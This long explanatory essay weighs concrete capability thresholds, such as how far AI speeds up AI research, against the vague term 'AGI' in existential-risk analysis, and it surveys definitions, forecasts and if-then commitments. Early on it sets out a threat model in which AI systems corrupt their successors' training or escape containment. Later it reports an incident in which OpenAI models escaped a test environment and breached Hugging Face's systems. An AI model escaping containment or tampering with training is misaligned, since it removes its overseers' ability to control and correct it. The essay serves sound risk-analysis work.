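# Should existential-risk analysis use concrete capability thresholds instead of AGI?

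## What a threshold does in an analysis of existential risk

Existential safety is the effort to prevent human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so analysts need a way to specify which systems they mean. They usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Some forecasters, researchers and AI companies instead use a capability threshold, which is a stated level of AI ability or effect at which a judgement of risk or a required action changes. A prominent candidate is how much AI speeds up AI research.

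The interest in research comes from a particular account of how things could go wrong, set out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). As AI takes over improving AI, progress could accelerate sharply, and people could lose the expertise and opportunities they need to find and fix faults. AI systems with aims their makers did not intend could then corrupt the training of their successors or escape the environments meant to contain them. At the extreme, humanity could be marginalized or go extinct. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff as well as academics, consider these outcomes uncertain but serious enough to prepare for.

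### Three jobs for one word

A threshold can be an event whose date people forecast, a premise in an account of how harm happens, or a trigger for action. A definition that suits one of these jobs may be useless for another.

A forecast can be scored only if people can recognise the event once it has happened. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, note that prediction platforms have to write concrete criteria for any question about AGI. These criteria describe something narrower than most people mean by the word, and therefore easier to reach, which probably makes the forecast dates too early. Survey dates also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

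A threshold in an account of harm needs to sit at the right point in the causal chain. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automated research are still below the level that would set one off, and that newer systems are probably getting close. Such a level could exist and matter enormously even if no one could tell when AI had reached it. In that case, it would still be a good premise for the analysis, but it would work poorly in a company's policy.

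When a threshold serves as a trigger, somebody has to be able to detect the crossing in time and know what to do next. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is an early statement of how this might work. If a model has capability X, its developer must delay release or further development until precautions Y are in place. The paper's main example is a model that can talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. One attraction of such a commitment is that people can sign up to it without agreeing on whether the capability is two years away or fifty. It gives people who expect the capability soon the early precautions they want, while asking for little more than some testing if the capability never comes, as others expect.

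The right event to use as a trigger depends on the action it triggers. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a security concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. But some labour-market policies can wait until effects on jobs are visible.

### What "10% risk once we have AGI" means

Suppose an analyst says there is a 10% risk of existential catastrophe once we have AGI. The analyst bases this figure on 1,000 imagined futures, all equally likely. In all of them, AI comes to do most office work as well as a typical employee. In 600 of them, AI goes on to do all AI research without human labour, and in 400 of those, it eventually becomes better than the best human experts at everything.

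Of the 1,000 futures, 100 end in catastrophe. In 10 of those, AI never automates research. In 70, the catastrophe comes after AI automates research but before it outperforms experts in every field. In the other 20, it comes after both. The table gives the risk "once we have AGI" under three meanings of "AGI".

| What "AGI" means | Futures that reach it | Catastrophes afterwards | Risk once we have it | Catastrophes without it |
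|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| AI does all AI research | 600 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| AI beats the best experts at everything | 400 | 20 | 5% | 80 |

The analyst holds the same beliefs in every row. Risk rises to 15% under the research definition because that definition leaves out 400 futures that are nearly all safe. It falls to 5% under the strictest definition because most of the catastrophes have already happened by then. Anyone reassured by the 5% would be badly misreading it. Under that definition, someone who planned to take precautions "when AGI arrives" would never take them in 80 of the 100 futures that go wrong.

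An analysis could put the limit on risk itself instead of on an event, as other industries do. American aviation guidance, for example, holds that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on risk, compute and capabilities. It argues that a limit on risk is the most principled, but that estimates of risk from AI are too unreliable to decide anything by themselves. Compute, the processing power used to train a model, is easy to measure early on but a very imperfect guide to danger, so the paper recommends using it only to pick out models for closer study. Capabilities fall between the two. The paper recommends deciding what risk is acceptable, using that to help choose capability thresholds, and then acting mainly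 on those thresholds.

That seems right as far as it goes, though it leaves open which capabilities to choose.

### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

AI companies began publishing capability thresholds in late 2023, without explaining how they had arrived at them. The idea of holding candidates to stated criteria comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses "tripwire" for a capability that could pose a serious catastrophic risk and should therefore set off strong, possibly costly precautions. A good tripwire meets five criteria:

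- It has a plausible threat model, meaning an account of how a model with this capability would endanger society if its developer released it widely without special precautions.
- Cutting the risk to a low level could take difficult measures, such as safeguards that users cannot talk their way around, or security that can keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model.
- Without those measures the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
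- The description is clear enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The second criterion leaves out catastrophes that are easy to prevent, however bad they would be, because developers can take a cheap precaution as soon as the risk looks at all likely, without first agreeing on when to act. Thresholds are useful when precautions are expensive or take years to prepare.

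Limit evals deal with a weakness of ordinary tests, most of which are much easier than the dangerous task. Failing an ordinary test is reassuring, because a model that cannot answer textbook biology questions will not be much use to a bioterrorist, but passing one shows very little. A limit eval might require the model to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task as hard as making a biological weapon. Karnofsky argues that if a model can do this, no practical test remains that could show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and its developer should assume that it may well have it. Designers can also work backwards from the limit eval to cheaper tests of the skills it requires.

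For existential safety, the third criterion is far too lax. Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack that did not threaten human survival. An existential version must require a credible path to extinction or permanent loss of control. The other four criteria need little change.

Karnofsky presents all this as a sketch. When he wrote it, none of the threat models had led to an in-depth public report, and he sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability, which a working trigger would need. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That is a reason to compare his criteria with other people's, though nothing in them obviously favours either company.

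One of the paper's six candidate tripwires is AI research, which has two versions. In the first, AI can do all the work of a top company's main capability research teams, or the equivalent, at a similar total cost. In the second, AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, by any mechanism, compared with the pace of 2022–2024. Karnofsky also values this tripwire as an early sign of AI that can do research in other fields, because developers have strong reasons to automate their own work first. On how soon this might happen, Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

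### How a model is made, and what AI researchers do

Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, as training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems, often in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. A training run can take three months or more.

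AI progress comes from more compute or from better use of it. More compute means more and better chips, and the factories and data centres behind them take years to build. Better use, called software progress, means improved algorithms, data and methods, which let a developer get a stronger model out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better model to help develop its successor almost at once.

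*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four activities. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mixture of training data would make a model better at mathematics. The first activity is having that idea and deciding that it deserves attention before a dozen others. The second is designing an experiment, which includes writing and debugging code and assembling the data. The third is running the experiment, which may only involve starting a program, or may involve spreading the job over many machines, watching for failures and sometimes stepping in by hand. The fourth is analysing the results to work out whether the gain is real and what to try next. Research on safety and security consists of the same activities.

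Most existing tests cover the programming. There is much less evidence about choosing ideas, so a high score on a test of "AI research" may be weak evidence of skill at a large part of the job.

### Early signs, false alarms and missed alarms

A leading indicator changes before the event that people care about and a lagging indicator changes afterwards, so the same measurement can lead one event and lag another. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat scores on research tasks as leading indicators, because a model can show it can do the work before a company reorganises around it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, put the same scores among "lagging proxies" for how much AI has already automated. Both descriptions are defensible. Test scores come before widespread use, widespread use comes before any acceleration of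 progress, and acceleration comes before the very powerful systems that existential safety is about. Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains, but it would come too late for somebody who wanted to act before the acceleration started.

An indicator also needs a specified value before it can serve as a threshold. Bodkin and colleagues ask what value of these measurements would mean that the risk had become excessive, and an upward trend alone doesn't establish that value.

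Wherever a threshold is set, it can raise a false alarm when there is no danger or miss a danger that is present. Testing can cause both errors. A model may pass a test because it has memorised similar problems, which can raise a false alarm, or fail because the testers did not prompt it well or give it the right tools, which can hide a real danger. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a buffer, so that precautions start when tests suggest that the capability is near, rather than when it is clearly present. A buffer gives more time to respond and reduces missed alarms, but it increases false ones.

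The invented futures show the same trade-off. An alarm set at office work sounds in all 1,000 and misses no catastrophe, but 900 of those futures would have ended safely. An alarm set at full research automation sounds in 600 futures, 510 of them safe, and misses 10 catastrophes. One set at superiority over all experts misses 80. The research setting looks best, but that result depends on the numbers chosen for the example and assumes the alarm leaves enough time to act. An alarm that sounds a week before the catastrophe would count as a success here, even though it would be nearly useless.

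How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm the response does. Sarma and colleagues warn against arguing that precaution always does little harm compared with catastrophe. Premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research that nobody will know was missing. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and slow to appear. When the risk is extinction, the argument for accepting many false alarms is still strong, at least if the response is modest, such as closer testing or better security, but it is weaker if the response is to halt development.

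Researchers are divided over "red lines", limits whose crossing should bring a big response from developers or governments. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews about them with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One said that drawing red lines too early could hold back beneficial work and drawing them too late would be useless. Another, a forecaster, raised a problem for any concrete threshold: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a model can reach it without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), so the interviews cannot show how common these views are.

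Sarma and colleagues go further and advise against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically set off a response. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were expected to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. Yet they also want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. The two positions are compatible if crossing a threshold requires people to reexamine their assumptions before deciding how to respond. This approach tolerates false alarms well, but it gives up much of what Karnofsky wanted from a tripwire, which was to have the difficult precautions ready before anyone needed them.

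## Why AGI is a poor dividing line, and attempts to repair it

The term AGI goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it in writing about nanotechnology and international security. He meant AI that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation, a definition quoted in an overview of the term by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Researchers revived the term in the early 2000s to contrast their ambitions with the "narrow" AI of the time, which did single jobs such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. Since then, companies and researchers have used it for several quite different achievements.

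### What each definition counts as success

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, collected some of the main definitions of AGI for a 2026 essay urging people to stop using the term. The table paraphrases four of them and adds, for each, an example of a system that would not meet it.

| Whose definition | What counts as success | A system that would fail |
|---|---|---|
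| OpenAI (2018 charter) | Outperforming people, with a high degree of autonomy, at most economically valuable work | A brilliant adviser that needs a person to direct every step |
| Google DeepMind | Being at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks | A system that excels at office work but at little else that people use their minds for |
| Demis Hassabis | Showing all the cognitive capabilities that people have | A system that lacks only one of them, such as lasting memory |
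| François Chollet | Efficiently learning new skills outside the training data | A system that does every existing job after vast training, but picks up new ones slowly |

OpenAI's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform people, whereas Google DeepMind's only requires it to match them. OpenAI's definition also depends on which work people pay for. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a stricter test than the company does, since a system fails it if it lacks even one ability. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of tests, cares less about what a system can already do than about how it handles something new.

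Chollet's definition comes with the most direct attempt at a test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for Astra, which OpenAI released that September. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. With that software, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

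ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. The games are closed and predictable, unlike the world, and the group warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. That position is sensible, but it means the test can count against AGI and cannot establish it. The word "efficiently" is also open to dispute, because Astra is efficient when measured by moves in a new game but very inefficient when measured by how much text a system must read before it can play at all.

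### Why a vague term stopped working

Toner does not object to vagueness itself, since people manage to talk about love and justice, which are also vague. When all existing AI was narrow, every definition of AGI described something far beyond it in roughly the same direction, so people using different definitions could still understand each other well enough.

The differences between definitions of AGI matter because AI's abilities turned out to be jagged, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others. A system can easily satisfy a definition that stresses its strengths while badly failing one that stresses its weaknesses. If AI had improved evenly, as once seemed possible, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time, and the differences might never have mattered.

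Toner finally argues that the term "AGI" has become misleading because AI now meets some people's definitions of it but falls well short of others'. One person may use it for a chatbot with good tools and another for AI that could run a civilisation without humans, without either noticing the difference. Toner thinks the term had stopped being useful by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

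The reaction to Astra fits this account. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang, using criteria the consultancy had published in 2025. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dated AGI to the first large language models, years earlier, while Joscha Bach, another long-standing AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system would not have to devour the entire internet. Better tests of Astra would settle little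 of this disagreement, which is mostly about what "AGI" should mean.

Toner's alternative depends on what a speaker wants the word to do. Someone who expects AI to bring about a sharp change in the world should name the event and say why it would have that effect. Her examples are:

- full research automation, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses;
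- AI that no longer needs people for energy or chips and could therefore dispense with them;
- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or use "superintelligence". That term is also vague, but it refers to something far enough beyond current AI to give a useful sense of direction.

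For existential-risk analysis, the main advantage of Toner's list is that it gives a reason to care about each event. Some of the events are no easier to recognise than AGI. "As adaptable as humans", for example, is close to Chollet's definition and has the same problems. Toner also recommends vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, or all humans being dead. These would be easy to recognise, but they would come too late to serve as triggers for precautions.

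### Whether any level of capability is special

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a better definition would not help. In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they argue that no level of general capability has special significance, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI shouldn't change anyone's plans.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had an unmistakable goal, an explosion, and reaching it changed the world almost at once. They expect that reaching AGI will be neither observable nor immediately important. Businesses must first develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments must adapt their laws. That process took decades with electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted.

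They base their argument about catastrophe on a distinction between capability, or how well a system solves the tasks it receives, and power, or its ability to change its surroundings. Their example is the "powerful AI" described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Its ability to prove unsolved theorems is a capability, while its freedom to order materials and direct experiments is power that people would have to grant. Since people can withhold that power at any level of capability, Narayanan and Kapoor see no critical point beyond which human control becomes infeasible.

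Parts of this argument also count against other thresholds. A threshold based on a benchmark gives developers a reason to train for that benchmark, whether it tests for AGI or for skill at AI research. A threshold based on capability alone also leaves out what a company allows its systems to do.

The argument about slow adoption is much weaker against a threshold for AI research, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research almost immediately, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they operate. A threshold can also be useful even if nothing changes suddenly when it is crossed. Driving becomes more dangerous as blood alcohol rises, with no sudden jump at the legal limit, but drivers and police still need a specific number.

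An incident that came to light in July 2026 also casts doubt on the separation between capability and power. According to Axios, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had decided to give them that power. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation would have contained the models, and perhaps it would have. But the incident suggests that more capable systems can acquire some power for themselves, so the level of capability matters more than their essay allows.

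Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps build better AI. They doubt that it will accelerate out of control, because research also depends on compute, on slow data collection and on scientists not all chasing the same popular ideas. They accept that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for the loop. They note that AGI definitions would not provide that warning, because AGI could arrive long before or after such a loop.

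### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause's revisions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's public definition of AGI at the time, set out in its charter, was based on economically valuable work and gave neither company a way to establish that AGI had been achieved. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

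In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged.

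Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms that do not mention AGI. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that it had been removed.

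Commercial bargaining probably explains much of this history, since Microsoft had good reason to want rights that OpenAI could not cancel by declaring that it had reached AGI. Still, two companies with billions of dollars at stake tried using a profit figure and then a panel to determine when AGI had arrived, and ended up preferring fixed dates.

By September 2026, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without affecting the contract. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes remarks from The New Stack in which he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that Astra's launch materials did not include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work. GDPval would have been the obvious place to look for evidence that Astra met the charter's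 definition.

A much more concrete threshold did affect the same launch. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which ties capability thresholds to safeguards. The AGI label had no such safeguards attached. Roughly, a model at the critical level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing once it saw that Astra could reach the threshold, and it restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. This does not show whether those precautions were enough.

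### Forecasts of different events

Like the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a survey from April and May 2026 gave dates decades apart for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute reports it in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

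The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050. The median date among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047. The median expert also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The two expert dates are twenty years apart because the questions were about different events.

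A headline figure of "AGI by 2050" would leave out several other details. The experts' answers imply a 50% chance by 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the figure to about 40%. The forecast is also for when panelists agree that AGI has arrived, which could be later than when the technology exists. And because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, a single one that is hard to automate could delay the date. AI might automate all AI research while still being a mediocre psychotherapist, and the forecast would then put AGI after the event that matters more for existential safety. The report's own footnote describes a different milestone, in which AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

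*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a much narrower milestone called Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. An early forecast for Automated Coder and a late one for the survey's AGI could both be right.

Forecasters can also find out sooner whether they are wrong about narrow events. The survey asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts could learn within weeks that their forecast was probably too low, but nobody can yet check the date of 2050.

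### Attempts to measure AGI

One possible repair is to make AGI measurable. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a scale. "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" AGI outperforms everyone. The paper placed the chatbots of its day at the lowest of these levels.

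This separates how general a system is from how well it performs, which makes the argument somewhat less contentious. Agüera y Arcas can say that early language models were general, and a sceptic can answer that they were not very good, without contradiction. But the paper did not provide tests for assigning the levels. It is also unclear where to place a system with uneven abilities, such as one that is superhuman at mathematics but worse than an unskilled person at remembering yesterday's conversation.

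Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the measurements in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test scores. The theory now underlies most major intelligence tests, and it divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. The paper selects ten broad abilities, gives each 10% of the total score, and specifies tasks for the narrower abilities inside them. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

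| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

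The method has two strengths. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can vary the wording to catch a model that has memorised the answers. It also shows where a system is weak. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which the paper tests with requests such as recalling an address from earlier in the day. Developers partly make up for this weakness by letting models read very long documents or search for information. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds can make AI look more general than it is.

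In August 2026, the project page from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it was no help in the argument about Astra a few weeks later.

The total can also hide serious weaknesses. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights give a system credit for speed even if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

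In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculates the total so that weak areas count for more. With an ordinary average, strength in one area fully makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so one very low score drags down the result. A harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results over a continuous range of formulas, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the harmonic mean. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (in Fourati's version of the data) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

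Penalising weak areas makes sense, but it introduces new arbitrary choices. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number, which gives a mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% would have given 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in Chollet's series. This is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests have no common scale.

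A deeper problem with borrowing tests from psychology is that the adapted questions may not measure the same property in machines as in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that nobody has established whether they do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short test can support a broad conclusion about a person. There is much less reason to expect this pattern in AI, because its abilities are jagged.

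Even a perfect measurement of this kind would be a poor guide to existential risk. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts for 1% of the total, the same as planning. A developer could raise the score by improving a model's sense of rhythm, which would not make catastrophe more likely unless generality itself is the source of danger, as some researchers believe. Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a measure of danger. They list other types of AI that could come before or after AGI, including AI that can create pandemic pathogens, AI that can sustain and defend itself, and "Recursive AI", which does all AI research without human input. An analyst worried about any of these would do better to measure it directly.

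The score has not ended the argument about the word "AGI" either. Marcus co-wrote the paper, but Forrester complains that when Astra came out, Marcus shifted the debate to a different list of ten requirements, several of them closer to superintelligence.

### Defining AI by its consequences

Another possible repair is to define AI by its effects on the world, however it achieves them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has suggested 10% economic growth as the mark of AGI, an example METR includes in its overview. The best-known such term is transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky popularised the term in 2016 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

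This avoids arguments over whether AI has to be humanlike, general or autonomous. It also covers futures in which specialised systems together transform the world although none of them is AGI. Experts seem to take such futures seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, they gave an average chance of 35% that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. The median expert's answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039. Comparing an average with a median is rough, but the gap suggests that many experts expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of the survey's definition of AGI.

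The disadvantage is that the effects can take a long time to appear. Suppose the AI of 2030 would transform the economy in twenty years, while the AI of 2035 would do it in two. The transformation would come in 2037 and be attributed to the later AI, though the earlier one would eventually have caused a transformation too. Analysts could defend either 2030 or 2035 as the arrival of transformative AI, but nobody would have seen the transformation in either year. The delay occurs because people need time to adopt a technology, and then to collect statistics and separate its effects from everything else that is going on. Growth was below 3% a year in the early Industrial Revolution, so somebody living through it would have had trouble noticing that it had started.

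Narayanan and Kapoor add that whether an AI meets such a definition depends as much on the world as on the AI. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which researchers can't determine by testing the AI in a laboratory.

Karnofsky's later term PASTA ("process for automating scientific and technological advancement"), from 2021, goes partway back to defining AI by its capabilities. It refers to AI that can do essentially all the human work of speeding up science and technology. The definition identifies a way AI could become transformative and leaves out abilities unrelated to research. It is also easier to investigate in advance, since testers can give a system research to do. But it covers every science, including those that depend on slow laboratory work, so AI could automate its own development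 well before it qualifies as PASTA.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger designed the term "prepotent AI" specifically for existential safety. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), they call AI prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. The system need not be generally intelligent. It might be prepotent because it copies itself very quickly or is unusually good at influencing people. The definition does not require harm, but Critch and Krueger argue that most of the ways such a system could transform the Earth would be fatal to people, because people can survive only in a narrow range of physical conditions.

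This threshold is a much better premise than AGI for an account of catastrophe, because it marks the point at which people can no longer correct a mistake. But it fails completely as a trigger for action, since the only conclusive evidence that a system is unstoppable is a failed attempt to stop it. Anyone who wants to act earlier has to work out which abilities would let a system become unstoppable, and test for those.

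## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

Skill at AI research is an obvious ability to test for, since an AI that has it could help build systems with most of the other abilities. But "AI makes our research three times faster" could refer to any of four quantities. The narrowest is the speed of coding, which is only part of the job. The second is the labour multiplier, which is how many times faster a company's researchers would have to work, at everything they do, to match the help AI gives them. The third is the speed of software progress, which excludes gains from extra chips. The fourth is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI itself improves, including through those gains.

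These numbers can be far apart at the same company in the same month. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this might imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output in a standard economic model rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Research also needs compute, and AI assistance does not supply it. Using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Kwa gives labour a weight of 0.55 and gets 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. The last row of the table adds the assumption that software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress and the rest continues at its old speed.

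| Quantity | What gets faster | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster coding | Producing code | 8 |
| Labour multiplier | All the researchers' work | 2.8 |
| Faster software progress | Improvement in algorithms, data and methods | 1.8 |
| Progress multiplier | Improvement in AI from all sources | 1.3 |

Even the eightfold figure is uncertain. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, or write code that was barely worth writing. Eight times as much code also doesn't have to mean that coding is eight times faster. Kwa calculates that if coding had shrunk to 17% of researchers' time, each hour of coding would have to produce about 23 times as much code as before.

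### Greenblatt's definition

The labour multiplier comes from Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). An AI has a labour multiplier of 3 if it helps a company make more powerful AI as much as having all its employees work three times faster would. The baseline is employees using only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, so a multiplier of 3 in 2026 doesn't mean that research labour has tripled since 2025. The definition leaves out research on chips and other hardware, an exclusion Greenblatt calls a pragmatic simplification.

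The company may spend as much on running AI assistants as it spends on salaries, which rules out systems that help only at a much higher price. Its staff also get a reasonable time to adapt, perhaps six months, while the AI stays the same, so that a model isn't underrated because people have not yet learned to use it. This means that nobody can observe a new model's multiplier on the day training ends, and nobody will ever observe it if a better model replaces that one after three months.

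Making people faster helps research much more than increasing their number by the same factor, because some steps have to happen one after another. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), making coders ten times faster has about the same effect as having a hundred times as many. A company that runs a hundred AI agents for every employee could therefore have a labour multiplier far below 100, even if each agent is as good as a person.

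Greenblatt wanted a way to specify levels of capability when discussing misalignment, for example when asking whether a safety measure would still work on a stronger system. He argues that people ultimately worry about AI that can greatly accelerate research, and that AI research matters most because it could quickly lead to much more capable systems. He avoids "AGI" because people use it for different levels. He calls one of those levels "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TEDAI, meaning AI that beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much.

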